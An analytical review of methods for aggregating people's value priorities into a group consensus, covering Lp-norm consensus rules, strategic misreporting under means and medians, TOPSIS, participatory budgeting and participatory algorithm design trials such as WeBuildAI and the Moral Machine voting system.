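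Treating countries as participants also affects which value comes first. Suppose each person had their own entry instead, 1 if they call religion important and 0 if they don't. Since the population-weighted mean is 0.495, slightly fewer than half would have a 1. By the formula for ones and zeros, the consensus would then stay below 0.5 at every finite p, so permissiveness would always lead. Religiosity leads at p = 3 only because the researchers grouped people by country before applying the rule.

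A consensus near 0.5 is also far from what most countries reported. Only Hungary, Lithuania and Russia are within 0.05 of the equal-weight figure at p = 1. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also let countries form separate agreements, with a moderate limit on how far each would move. The countries then split into a group that leaned towards religiosity, made up mostly of Eastern European countries along with Italy and Portugal, and a mostly Western European group that leaned towards permissiveness.

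### A share is not a strength

A country's share of religious people doesn't necessarily show how strongly anyone prefers religiosity. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues explain that the shares come from respondents' ratings of the importance of religion in their lives, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). Answers of 1 or 2 counted towards religiosity, and answers of 3 or 4 counted towards permissiveness.

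This coding discards the little that the survey recorded about strength of opinion. A country where 60 per cent answer 1 and 40 per cent answer 4 gets 0.60, and so does a country where 60 per cent answer 2 and 40 per cent answer 3, even though opinion is strongly divided in the first and mild in the second.

The question also didn't mention permissiveness, and being non-religious seems a poor substitute for it, judging by the survey's figures. Non-religious Georgians rate homosexual couples as parents at −0.60 and divorce at −0.32, while religious Danes rate them at 0.25 and 0.53. The method counts the Georgians towards permissiveness and the Danes towards religiosity, although the Danes are much more permissive on both issues.

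A share is a good measure of how many people hold a view, and at p = 2 with population weights the result is a headcount. At higher p, Georgia gains influence because its share, 0.94, is far from the other countries' shares. That influence depends on how many Georgians gave one of the two highest answers. A reader who takes the shares as strengths would wrongly attribute it to how deeply Georgians care about religion.

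### Treating places as quantities

The Dutch calculation has a similar weakness. A ranking records only order, but the rule subtracts one place from another. This treats the steps from first to second and from fourth to fifth as equal, although nobody asked residents whether they were.

For the five people, the result at p = 2 depends on this assumption. Suppose the step from first to second place is three times as large as the step from second to third, so that the places are worth 1, 2.5 and 3. Liberty's mean is still 1.8, but equality's rises from 1.6 to 1.9, so liberty now comes first.

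The medians become 1, 2.5 and 3, so their order stays the same. This holds for any renumbering that keeps the places in order, if the number of people is odd and they have equal influence. A researcher who has only rankings therefore has a good reason to prefer p = 1 that doesn't depend on any ethical theory.

Lera-Leri and colleagues gave tied values the same place. Without ties, the five places would add up to 15, but the five Dutch means at p = 2 add up to only 13.38, so ties must have been common. A resident who tied all five values might have a 1 for each or a 3 for each, depending on the numbering convention. At p = 2 this choice doesn't affect the order, since it moves all five means by the same amount, but it can change the order of the medians.

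### "Utilitarian" and "egalitarian"

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p an ethical principle. They describe the result at p = 1 as utilitarian and the result at p = ∞ as egalitarian. The labels come from earlier work, including *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2016), which presents three principles from social choice theory as special cases of minimising a distance. Lera-Leri and colleagues left out the Marxian principle because it often gives no solution, and extended the calculation to every p from 1 upwards.

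Utilitarians want to minimise the total loss to everyone. Minimising total distance (p = 1) does that only if each person's loss is proportional to the distance, at the same rate for everybody. If a person's loss instead grows with the square of the distance, the utilitarian rule is p = 2. The right p for a utilitarian therefore depends on how people's losses grow with distance, which a survey of rankings doesn't measure.

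Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, tested such assumptions on budgets. People in Israel gave their ideal division of a public budget among several areas, then chose between pairs of other budgets. Someone whose ideal is 50, 30 and 20 per cent, for example, might choose between 41, 30, 29 and 43, 40, 17. The first is closer to the ideal if we add up the gaps (18 against 20), but the second is closer if we square the gaps before adding them (158 against 162).

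The researchers ran 82 polls and analysed the 1,778 responses that passed their attention checks. Every distance in the family that p describes treats increases and decreases of the same size alike, and treats all areas alike. Fewer than 10 per cent of participants chose consistently with both symmetries at least 90 per cent of the time. Most people, for example, preferred giving health five points too many to giving it five too few, or minded a gap in health more than the same gap in culture. But almost 90 per cent answered as if a budget improves as it moves straight towards their ideal. Distance is therefore a reasonable rough guide to what people dislike, though probably not accurate enough to settle whether 1.6 beats 1.8. The study was about money, and people may judge rankings of values differently.

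"Egalitarian" fits even less well. An egalitarian in the sense Lera-Leri and colleagues take from Rawls gives priority to the worst-off, whereas p = ∞ gives priority to whoever is furthest from the rest. The fact that many Georgians are religious is no reason to think they are badly off. The published formula uses the largest gap in any single place or cell rather than each person's overall distance, so someone who differs from the group by two places on one value counts for more than someone who differs by one and a half places on all five. Abia Alonso and colleagues instead add up each person's whole distance before applying p. Their version does protect people, but it protects those with the most unusual views rather than the worst-off.

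Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend p = ∞ for decisions such as replacing stairs with ramps, which matter greatly to a minority. But people who use wheelchairs may rank values much as their neighbours do and have more at stake, in which case a high p would not help them. They also suggest an intermediate p to make up for the low turnout of poorer residents. This helps poorer residents only if their priorities are unusual, and it helps anyone else with unusual priorities just as much. The influence weights are a better tool. If poorer residents make up 40 per cent of a city but 20 per cent of the sample, giving each of them an influence of 2 and everyone else 0.75 restores their 40 per cent share.

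Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how far the result at each p lies from the results at p = 1 and p = ∞. The halfway point was near p = 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data. The Dutch ranking became almost the same as at p = ∞ only after p = 13, while the European priorities did so after p = 6. The halfway point can differ between priorities and interpretation in the same survey, so they allow a different p for each. The plots show how sensitive a result is to p, but using them to choose p is risky because anyone who sees the results first can pick the winner. With population weights, the choice between p = 2 and p = 3 determines whether permissiveness or religiosity wins.

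### Who gains by exaggerating

When a group's priorities are combined by taking the mean, people can gain by overstating their own. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, give the example of a voter who wants to split a budget 60 to 40 but asks for 100 to 0. The same can happen with weights on values. If Ana wants liberty to have a weight of 0.6 and four others each want 0.4, the mean is 0.44 when everyone reports honestly. By reporting 1, Ana raises it to 0.52, which is closer to her preferred weight.

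The median is 0.4 whatever she reports. Even if the others disagreed among themselves, lying could only leave the median where it was or move it further from her own favourite. The economist Hervé Moulin proved that this is no accident. When people are choosing one number, and each prefers results closer to their own favourite on either side, the rules that never reward lying are all medians of some kind. (The theorem covers rules that treat everyone alike and don't jump when a report changes slightly.)

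When a group uses medians to keep reports honest, a bare majority can take everything. If 100 people want all the money to go to one project and 99 want it all to go to another, the median gives the first project everything, while the mean gives it just over half. Freeman and colleagues avoid this by adding fixed dummy reports before taking the median. Suppose three of five residents want liberty to have a weight of 1 and two want 0. With dummy reports of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the median of all eleven numbers is 0.6, the same as the residents' mean, and still nobody can gain by lying.

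With three or more values, separate medians need not add up to the right total. If three people each put all their weight on a different value, the median weight is 0 for every value. If each instead splits the weight equally between a different pair of values, all three medians are 0.5. Rescaling the medians so that they sum to 1 can bring back the reward for lying, as an example from Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, shows. Five voters divide 100 units among three projects:

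| | First project | Second project | Third project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Voter 2 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| Voter 3 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| Voter 4 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Voter 5 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Medians | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Rescaled medians | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 |

If voter 1 reports 35, 35 and 30, the medians become 10, 10 and 30. Rescaling doubles them to 20, 20 and 60, which is exactly what voter 1 wanted.

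Freeman and colleagues also avoid this problem. They move the dummy reports until the medians add up to the right total, and they prove that people still can't gain by lying if they judge a result by adding up its gaps from their ideal. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) notes that the guarantee fails if people prefer results closer to their ideal but don't measure closeness this way. The polls by Amster and colleagues suggest that this is true of most people.

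Rankings have a loophole of their own, because a person may care more about which value comes first than about each value's exact place. Take three people and four values:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Liberty | Equality | Security | Tradition |
| Ben | Equality | Liberty | Security | Tradition |
| Carla | Security | Liberty | Tradition | Equality |

The median places are 2 for liberty, 2 for equality, 3 for security and 4 for tradition, so liberty and equality tie for first. If Ana swaps equality and tradition on her list, equality's median drops to 4 and tradition's rises to 3, leaving liberty alone in first place. Medians are safe from this kind of manipulation only if Ana also cares where equality ends up.

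People misreport their preferences to shift the mean when they can see how. In a laboratory experiment, Puppe and Rollmann had groups of five divide a budget among three projects, with payoffs that depended on how close the result was to each person's assigned ideal. Under the mean, participants tended to report extremes, at least when the best strategy was easy to spot. Under rescaled medians, they were honest more often, though less often than the theory predicted, and none of them found the profitable misreports that the rescaling allowed. The medians also produced higher total payoffs than the mean.

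The problem also arises in AI training. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a median-based rule for training a system on the judgements of people with different preferences, some of whom may misreport them. People can gain less by lying as the amount of data grows, but there is a trade-off between discouraging lies and training the best system for the people involved.

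Residents of Súdwest-Fryslân were not asked to rank their values, so they had little chance to misreport their rankings. They could still have exaggerated their support for one policy by giving it all 100 points.

### When the group rejects what everyone accepts

Combining people's priorities and interpretations separately can produce a result that every member of the group disagrees with. Suppose Ana cares only about liberty and Ben cares only about security. The council proposes a neighbourhood watch scheme. Ana and Ben each rate the scheme from −1 to 1 on both values, and doing nothing scores 0.

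| | Weight on liberty | Weight on security | Rating for liberty | Rating for security | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Ana thinks the scheme would free people to go out at night but attract trouble. Ben thinks it would make the streets safer but lead neighbours to spy on each other. Both support it, with a score of 0.8. But the averaged value system gives it 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.1, so the group rejects it. With two people of equal influence, every finite p above 1 gives the same averages, so the group would still reject the scheme if it used another p in that range.

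The separate averages lose the connection between what a person cares about and how that person sees the option. Ana's rating of −1 for security has no effect on her own decision, since she gives security no weight. In the group's value system it counts as much as Ben's 0.8. For each value, the loss is the covariance between weights and ratings:

average of (weight × rating) = average weight × average rating + covariance

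Here the covariance is 0.45 for each value, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.8 and −0.1. If everyone shares an interpretation, or everyone has the same weights, the covariance is zero, and averaging the parts gives the same score as averaging people's scores. The risk of error is greatest when people see an option as good for whatever they value most. This is probably common, since supporters of a policy like to think it serves their own ideals.

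In the European data, the two methods give similar scores. For divorce, the separate means at p = 2 with equal weights give the group a score of about 0.163, and averaging the 34 countries' own scores gives 0.167. For homosexual couples as parents, the scores are −0.135 and −0.128. The scores are close because two effects nearly cancel out. In the more religious countries, both religious and non-religious people tend to judge both issues more harshly, which makes the covariance negative for religiosity and positive for permissiveness. These are national averages, however, and the effects among individuals could be much larger.

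## Calculations on survey data: from value systems to a group decision

Ana and Ben both supported the neighbourhood watch scheme, but the average of their value systems rejected it. To avoid such results, a group could judge a consensus by the decisions it leads to rather than by how close its weights and ratings are to everyone's. Under this principle, which Abia Alonso and colleagues call minimal decision divergence, the decisions that follow from the consensus value system should be as similar as possible to those that follow from each person's own. In a participatory budget, each resident's value system would produce a list of projects to fund, and the best consensus is the one whose list differs least from the residents' lists.

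### Measuring how far decisions differ

Abia Alonso and colleagues leave building specific rules to later work. Any such rule needs a measure of how different two decisions are, the simplest being whether they are the same. For instance, the three residents gave liberty weights of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1. Averaging these weights led to policy Y, which promotes equality, though two of the residents preferred policy X, which promotes liberty. Any liberty weight above 0.5 leads to X, which goes against only one resident's preference.

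With this measure, the rule just counts first choices, so the council learns no more than it would from a vote. It learns that it should adopt X, but not whether the group's weight on liberty is 0.51 or 0.99, since both lead to the same decision.

Abia and colleagues suggest extending Kemeny's rule so that it minimises the distance between decisions instead of between rankings of values. If a decision is a full ranking of the options, the distance could be the number of pairs of options that two rankings order differently. If it is a list of projects to fund, the distance could be the number of projects that appear on only one of two lists, or the total cost of those projects. The two budget measures can favour different results because one project, such as a school, may cost far more than another, such as a park bench.

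Some disagreements remain under any measure. If three residents each give a weight of 0.8 to a different value and each want a different budget, any choice goes against what two of them want.

### A rule that compares scores

Abia Alonso (2025) developed a rule on a similar principle in a master's thesis. It compares the scores people give to options, not their final choices. If Uᵢ(a) is person i's score for option a, and Uₛ(a) is the score that follows from the consensus weights, the rule chooses those weights to minimise

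Σᵢ Σₐ |Uᵢ(a) − Uₛ(a)|ᵖ

In this version, everyone uses the same interpretation, so people's scores differ only because their weights differ. The thesis compares the rule with one that minimises the gaps between the weights themselves.

At p = 2 both rules give the mean weights, because averaging weights and averaging scores are equivalent when everyone shares an interpretation. The rules also agree if there are only two values or only two people. In the example above, the mean weights favour Y, so the rule based on scores picks Y at p = 2, against the wishes of two of the three residents. Those two prefer X by only 0.1, while the third prefers Y by 0.8. Picking Y makes sense if the margins mean the same thing for everyone, but it does not minimise decision divergence in the plain sense.

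The rules come apart in an example about commuting by private car. Three people each care about one value only. Individual freedom gives the car a rating of 1, while environmentalism and transport efficiency each give it −1. A rule that compares weights gives each value a third. The rule that compares scores gives these results:

| p | Consensus score for the car | Weight on freedom | Weight on the other two values together |
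|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At p = 1, the weight on freedom falls to zero because the median person rates the car at −1. The published weights split the remaining weight equally between environmentalism and efficiency, but any other split gives the same score.

This is a general problem with working backwards from decisions to values. Abia Alonso states that the solution is unique for every p above 1, but this holds only if there are enough options to pin the weights down. The thesis also applies the rule to 36 European countries, with four values and two issues. Four weights that sum to 1 leave three numbers free, and scores on two issues can fix at most two of them. The first row of this table shows the published weights at p = ∞. The second row shows other weights that give the same scores:

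| | Religiosity | Permissiveness | Liberalism | Conservatism | Score for divorce | Score for homosexual couples as parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 0.257 | 0.090 | 0.341 | 0.312 | 0.219 | −0.072 |
| Alternative weights | 0.354 | 0.197 | 0.241 | 0.208 | 0.219 | −0.072 |

Liberalism comes first in one row and religiosity in the other. This doesn't matter for a verdict on the two issues alone, but it means the published weights are not a reliable guide to Europe's priorities or a sound basis for judging a third issue.

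### Several agreements instead of one

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues let a population split into groups instead of imposing a single consensus. Each person states their ratings and weights, and sets a limit on how far they will move on each. Two people are linked if their ratings differ by less than the smaller of their two rating limits and their weights differ by less than the smaller of their two weight limits.

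The calculation then runs in rounds. In each round, everyone moves a little towards the people they are linked to and a little back towards their own original position. They then recheck their links, dropping some and perhaps forming new ones. The pull towards the original position weakens over time, so people who remain connected, directly or through others, end up with the same ratings and weights. People need to share their current positions only with those they are linked to, which helps protect privacy. In the published tests, however, everyone could see everyone else.

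The agreed rating is a weighted average of the members' own ratings, in which each person's influence is

1 / (1 − w)²

Here w is the weight that person gives to the value in question. The idea is that people mind a change more when it concerns a value they care about. The four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing rate the car for safety as follows, with names added:

| | Rating | Weight on safety | Influence |
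|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 7 | 0.2 | 1.56 |
| Finn | 3 | 0.6 | 6.25 |
| Gita | 3 | 0.3 | 2.04 |
| Hugo | 1 | 0.4 | 2.78 |

If all four end up in one group, the agreed rating is 3.05, compared with a plain average of 3.5. Finn has four times as much influence as Eva.

This formula fixes the problem in the neighbourhood watch example. Suppose Ana gives liberty a weight of 0.9 and security 0.1, and Ben does the reverse. Ana rates the scheme 0.8 for liberty, and Ben rates it −1. Her influence on the liberty rating is 100 and his is about 1.2, so the agreed rating is 0.78. With the roles reversed, the agreed rating for security is also 0.78. The group now gives the scheme a score of 0.78 and accepts it, as both of them wanted. However, the agreed value system rates the scheme as good for both liberty and security, while Ana and Ben each think it is good for only one of them.

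A drawback of this repair is that it gives anyone who cares about the outcome a reason to sound more single-minded than they are. Finn, for example, could raise his influence on the safety rating from 6.25 to 25 by claiming a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.6.

### How the friends divide

The method measures the distance between two people's ratings by squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. Gita and Hugo are closest, at 4.7. Finn is 6.6 from Gita and 8.1 from both Eva and Hugo. Eva is 11.9 from Gita and 14.7 from Hugo. Suppose everyone's limit on weights is 0.5, which is wide enough for every pair, and everyone has the same limit on ratings:

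| Limit on ratings | Groups |
|---|---|
| 5 | Gita and Hugo together, Eva and Finn each alone |
| 7 | Finn, Gita and Hugo together, Eva alone |
| 8.5 | All four together |

Eva rated the car 7 and car sharing 1 on every value. With a limit of 7, she takes the car and the others choose car sharing. With a limit of 8.5, Eva is linked to Finn at the start, and Finn is linked to the other two. If the steps are small, all four then converge on one agreement, which favours car sharing by about 4.5 to 3.4.

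The agreement is also about 8.6 away from Eva's original ratings, slightly beyond her limit. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define an acceptable agreement as one within every member's limits, but their procedure checks only how far apart members' current positions are. A series of small compromises can therefore move someone past their limit. A final check against each person's original position would detect this.

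The limits are presented as a way to put minimal decision divergence into practice. The connection is fairly loose, because the same change in weights can strongly affect one person's decision without affecting another's. Finn prefers car sharing, but he would choose the car if his weights on power, tradition and safety changed from 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.35, 0.15 and 0.5, a distance of 0.19 and well within his limit. No change of weights would make Hugo choose the car.

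### The Dutch groups

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to 876 residents of Súdwest-Fryslân. Nobody had asked the residents how far they would move, so the researchers based the limits on the distances between pairs of residents. The limits ranged from the 25th percentile of these distances to the maximum.

| Limit | Groups | Average distance between members' ratings | Average distance between members' weights |
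|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 45 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Median | 8 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1.86 | 0.12 |
| Maximum | 1 | 2.47 | 0.25 |

The 45 groups consisted of one large group and many small ones, often with a single member. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues recommend the eight groups instead, which satisfied people almost as well.

They report much better results for individuals than under the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues. Some improvement was inevitable, because the new method maximises the same measure of satisfaction used in the comparison, and a smaller group's consensus can fit its members more closely. Splitting the town into 876 groups of one would give a perfect score. The comparison therefore shows how much satisfaction people lose under a single consensus, by this measure, but not how many groups a municipality should recognise. The limits should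 determine that number, and in this case the researchers chose the limits themselves.

### Which Europeans accept divorce

The tightest limit divided the 34 European countries into 11 groups, the median divided them into two, and the upper quartile left them in one. Of the two groups at the median, one leaned towards religiosity and the other towards permissiveness. The paper says that the more religious group judges both divorce and homosexual couples as parents more favourably, but the survey's figures for individual countries contradict this.

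We can check by applying the method's own formula to the 17 countries where more than half of respondents called religion important:

| | Homosexual parents, religious people | Homosexual parents, non-religious people | Divorce, religious people | Divorce, non-religious people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published as the permissive group | −0.62 | −0.38 | −0.37 | 0.15 |
| Published as the religious group | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
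| Recalculated for the 17 more religious countries | −0.61 | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0.14 |

The recalculated figures almost match the row with the permissive label, so the two labels must be swapped. The more religious countries judge both issues more harshly, as one would expect. In both groups, people accept divorce more readily than homosexual parents, whichever way the labels go.

The influence formula can also give one participant a lot of power. In the recalculation, Georgia has about half of the total influence among the 17 countries. Its weight on religiosity is 0.94, so its influence on religious people's average ratings is 1 / 0.06², or about 278, compared with 6.6 for Croatia. Without the formula, religious people's average rating of divorce in these countries would be −0.16 instead of −0.36.

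### Ranking options by closeness to an ideal

A group that has agreed on weights and ratings still has to turn them into a choice. It could use the additive score, but Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues use TOPSIS, short for Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution. The method puts all ratings on a common scale and multiplies them by the weights. It then imagines an ideal option, with the best rating on each value that any real option achieves, and a worst option, with the lowest ratings. Each real option gets a score for closeness:

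closeness = distance from worst / (distance from worst + distance from ideal)

An option that matches the ideal scores 1, and one that matches the worst scores 0.

Because the ideal and the worst come from the available options, adding a bad option can change the order of the others. In this example, liberty and equality have equal weights and already share a scale:

| | Liberty | Equality | Closeness with only A and B | Closeness with all three |
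|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | not on the list | 0 |

C is no better than B on liberty and far worse than A and B on equality, so nobody would choose it. Adding it to the list still moves B ahead of A, because B is now much further from the worst level of equality. An official who drafts the list of policies could add one like C to help a favourite. The additive score puts A ahead whether or not C is on the list.

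### Eight groups and one energy policy

These are the highest and lowest places that TOPSIS gave to the six energy policies in each of the eight Dutch groups:

| Group | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inhabitants do it themselves | Large-scale generation |
| 2 | The market decides | Municipality leads, inhabitants do it themselves |
| 3 | Major energy supplier | Municipality leads, inhabitants do it themselves, market decides, large-scale generation |
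| 4 | Municipality leads, large-scale generation, storage, major energy supplier | Inhabitants do it themselves |
| 5 | Municipality leads, inhabitants do it themselves | The market decides |
| 6 | Large-scale generation, storage | Major energy supplier |
| 7 | The market decides | Municipality leads, large-scale generation, storage |
| 8 | Major energy supplier | Inhabitants do it themselves |

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different policies in different areas, especially where most residents belong to one group. This works for local matters if like-minded people live near each other, but not for decisions that cover the whole municipality, such as whether to become a major supplier of energy to the rest of the country. The method offers no rule for making those decisions.

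Giving each group one vote would be a mistake, because a group of three people would have as much say as a group of three hundred. Becoming a major energy supplier would win the Borda count across the eight groups and would not lose a majority vote against any other policy, even though residents gave it fewer points than any other policy.

Counting groups by size is fairer, but the grouping may then achieve little. If each group's weights are plain averages of its members' weights, and the municipality averages the groups' weights in proportion to their size, the result is the average over all residents, which is the single consensus the groups were meant to replace. If the groups vote by size instead, a group with more than half the residents decides every vote, and members who disagree with their own group have no influence on the result.

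The groups are more useful for describing the disagreement. Officials could use them to see whom to bring into a negotiation and which policies are unacceptable to whom. Sharing is also easier when the decision is about money, because each group can have some of its projects funded. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) proposes a budgeting algorithm for people who choose both as voters and as groups, with citizens helping to design the algorithm.

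### Choosing rules by the values they promote

Sometimes a group has to choose a set of rules, or norms, with only a ranking of values to go on. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) gives the example of a country choosing norms for its airport borders. One norm promotes free movement by letting everybody cross freely. Six others promote safety: showing an identity card, showing a passport, passing a security check, and filling in a customs form (three separate norms, for everyone, foreigners only or locals only). Free crossing is incompatible with all six. The identity card and the passport are substitutes, so the country needs only one of them.

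The method first turns the ranking of values into a ranking of the sets of norms that promote each value. From this it derives a ranking of single norms, and then a ranking of all combinations of norms. It selects the highest-ranked combination that has no conflicts or redundancy. For instance, if one norm promotes the top value and two others promote a lower value, it selects the first norm and adds whichever of the others is compatible with it.

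A country that ranks free movement above safety will let everyone cross its border without checks. Serramia and colleagues deliberately avoid numbers because, in their earlier numerical method, several norms promoting a less important value could outweigh one promoting a more important value. For example, if free crossing earned two points and three safety norms (a passport, a security check and a customs form) earned one each, the safety norms would win by 3 to 2.

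But the new method gives the top value strict priority, which has its usual drawbacks. A country might care slightly more about free movement than about safety and still want passengers to pass a security check. The yes-or-no record of what each norm promotes also leaves out a lot. All six safety norms rank equally, so the ranking of values gives no reason to ask everyone for a customs form instead of only foreigners. Many people would object to singling out foreigners because it violates equality, but equality is not on the list of values.

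### Votes and values in one budget

A city with low turnout may want to respect the votes it has while taking account of everyone else. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting*, treat this as a decision with two criteria: how many votes the funded proposals received, and how well they fit the values of the population. A computer searches for the best set of proposals that the budget allows. This example, with invented numbers, shows how it can work. The city has 100,000 euros to spend on a cycle path for 60,000 and two smaller projects for 40,000 each, so it can afford any two of the three:

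| Funded projects | Votes | Fit with values | Votes as share of maximum | Fit as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle path and playground | 850 | 5 | 100% | 42% |
| Cycle path and home visits for the elderly | 830 | 11 | 98% | 92% |
| Playground and home visits for the elderly | 680 | 12 | 80% | 100% |

Counting votes alone selects the first row. An egalitarian treatment of the two criteria compares the rows by the lower of their two percentages and selects the second row, where that figure is highest. Choosing the second row over the first reduces voter support by 2 per cent and more than doubles the fit with the population's values.

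Serramia and colleagues tested their method on two real participatory budgets. They found that a city can combine the two criteria in an egalitarian way without necessarily going against what citizens voted for. According to Abia and colleagues, the compromise was almost optimal for participants' priorities and largely satisfied people who had not taken part. Serramia and colleagues say such results may encourage governments to widen the aims of participatory budgets and put more money into them. New York's participatory budget in 2023 was only 30 million dollars, out of a city budget of 106 billion.

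This is the most practical of the proposals described here because it keeps the votes and uses values only as a second criterion, which limits the damage from an error in the value system. But if wealthier residents are also more likely to answer the values survey, the correction will repeat the bias of the vote. The city also has to decide whom the value system should cover. If it covers everyone, voters count twice, once through their votes and once through their values.

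### Letting people choose the principle

Trevorrow and Ajmeri (2025), in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, object that officials usually choose p by themselves. In their example, Alice and Charlie live in a city that must allocate hospital resources and decide where to build a metro station. Charlie wants the station near his home, but as a utilitarian he would accept a station elsewhere as right for the city, even though it would do nothing for his personal values. Alice is an egalitarian and wants every district to have access. A method that uses only personal values misses these views on how the group should decide.

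In their method, people therefore report how they rank personal values and how strongly they prefer one ethical principle to another. Alice might prefer egalitarianism to utilitarianism with a grade of 0.9. The method combines the group's grades and converts the result into a single p between the utilitarian and egalitarian ends of the scale. It then uses that p to combine people's priorities and their judgements of each action. Another citizen, Bob, wants egalitarian decisions in the hospital and utilitarian ones on the metro, so the city may need a different p for each.

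Combining the grades itself requires an aggregation rule, and therefore a value of p. Trevorrow and Ajmeri combine the grades at many values of p and average the results. This is reasonable, but they are still choosing the method for the citizens, including which values of p to average over.

The test of the method used European Social Survey data on people's values and their views on possible EU policies, along with artificial data on their principles. The method did better than the alternatives on measures of representativeness and fairness when people's principles matched their personal values, and also when the measures took account of people's principles. The second result is less impressive because the competing methods never used data on principles.

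Translating a principle into a number is a bigger difficulty. When Alice says that a hospital should treat all patients as equals, she is talking about beds and doctors. The method treats her answer as support for a high p, which favours people with unusual views. Alice might be horrified to learn that her answer had given more influence to a small group who think the hospital should turn foreigners away. The city would have to explain to her what p does and ask again before using her answer.

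## Trials with participants: moral priorities used to set a shared rule

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long trial in Pittsburgh with a charity called 412 Food Rescue. Participants could look at a model of their own priorities, correct it, and then use it to vote on their behalf. In Súdwest-Fryslân, by contrast, nobody asked residents whether the rankings that researchers estimated for them were right.

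### Who should get the food

The charity's volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Employees chose where each donation went, and on a busy day an employee might have to place more than 100. They often made the convenient choice, so 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would send more food where the need was greatest, but this could mean longer drives for the volunteers because donors are often in wealthier areas.

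Staff emailed their contacts, and the researchers accepted people roughly in the order they replied while keeping a mix of organisations. The 23 initial participants, counting a couple who took part together as one, were the three employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donors. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions.

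Participants compared pairs of recipient organisations that differed in travel time, local poverty, size, time since the last donation and a few other features. A computer learned from these answers how much weight each person gave to each feature. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, answer a new set of comparisons if they had changed their minds, and choose which model should represent them. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model. One of the other five, a shelter director, chose his own rule because he trusted his principles more than his case-by-case judgements. His rule matched 76 per cent of his answers, while the learned model matched 90 per cent.

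The two methods could give the same person different priorities. One employee's written rule favoured poor areas, but when she compared realistic cases she thought about travel time. She chose the learned model because she decided that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A researcher using only one method would not have noticed the conflict.

For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings by Borda count. All but one of the participants thought that people's roles should affect their influence. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Lee and colleagues used these shares, so the three employees together had 46 per cent of the votes, compared with the 20 per cent they would have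 had if the 15 people who finished had each had an equal vote. Self-interest doesn't explain the shares very well, since the donors also gave their own group little say.

An employee sees the top twelve organisations and makes the final decision. Often none of the twelve was any group's first choice, because the Borda count tends to reward options that most people rank fairly high. Seven participants asked to see the groups' first choices as well. In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the employees had, with no loss of efficiency. This test can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new routes.

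Later researchers have borrowed the idea more often than repeated the trial. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that people who contribute models to a shared AI system could have those models rank the options, then combine the rankings by Borda count. The researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally, so they have not yet tried this voting method.

### Voting on car accidents

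The other early attempt had many more participants, but each did much less. Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill, in sessions of 13 dilemmas. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices from 1,303,778 people. It described each outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many were pregnant women, male athletes or dogs.

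For each visitor they fitted a set of weights β, using the formula

P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

Here x and z list the features of the two outcomes. The function Φ converts the difference between the outcomes' weighted totals into a probability, much as the Bradley-Terry model did for the Swiss train travellers. The researchers then averaged all 1.3 million sets of weights. In an emergency, the car would choose the outcome that scored highest under the averaged weights, but only if no technical solution or legal rule had already settled the matter.

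Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, for a single averaged model of this kind, the Borda count and many other voting rules all give the same winner. The rules agree only because the averaging has already resolved the disagreements between people, so the result merely appears to remove the problem of choosing a rule.

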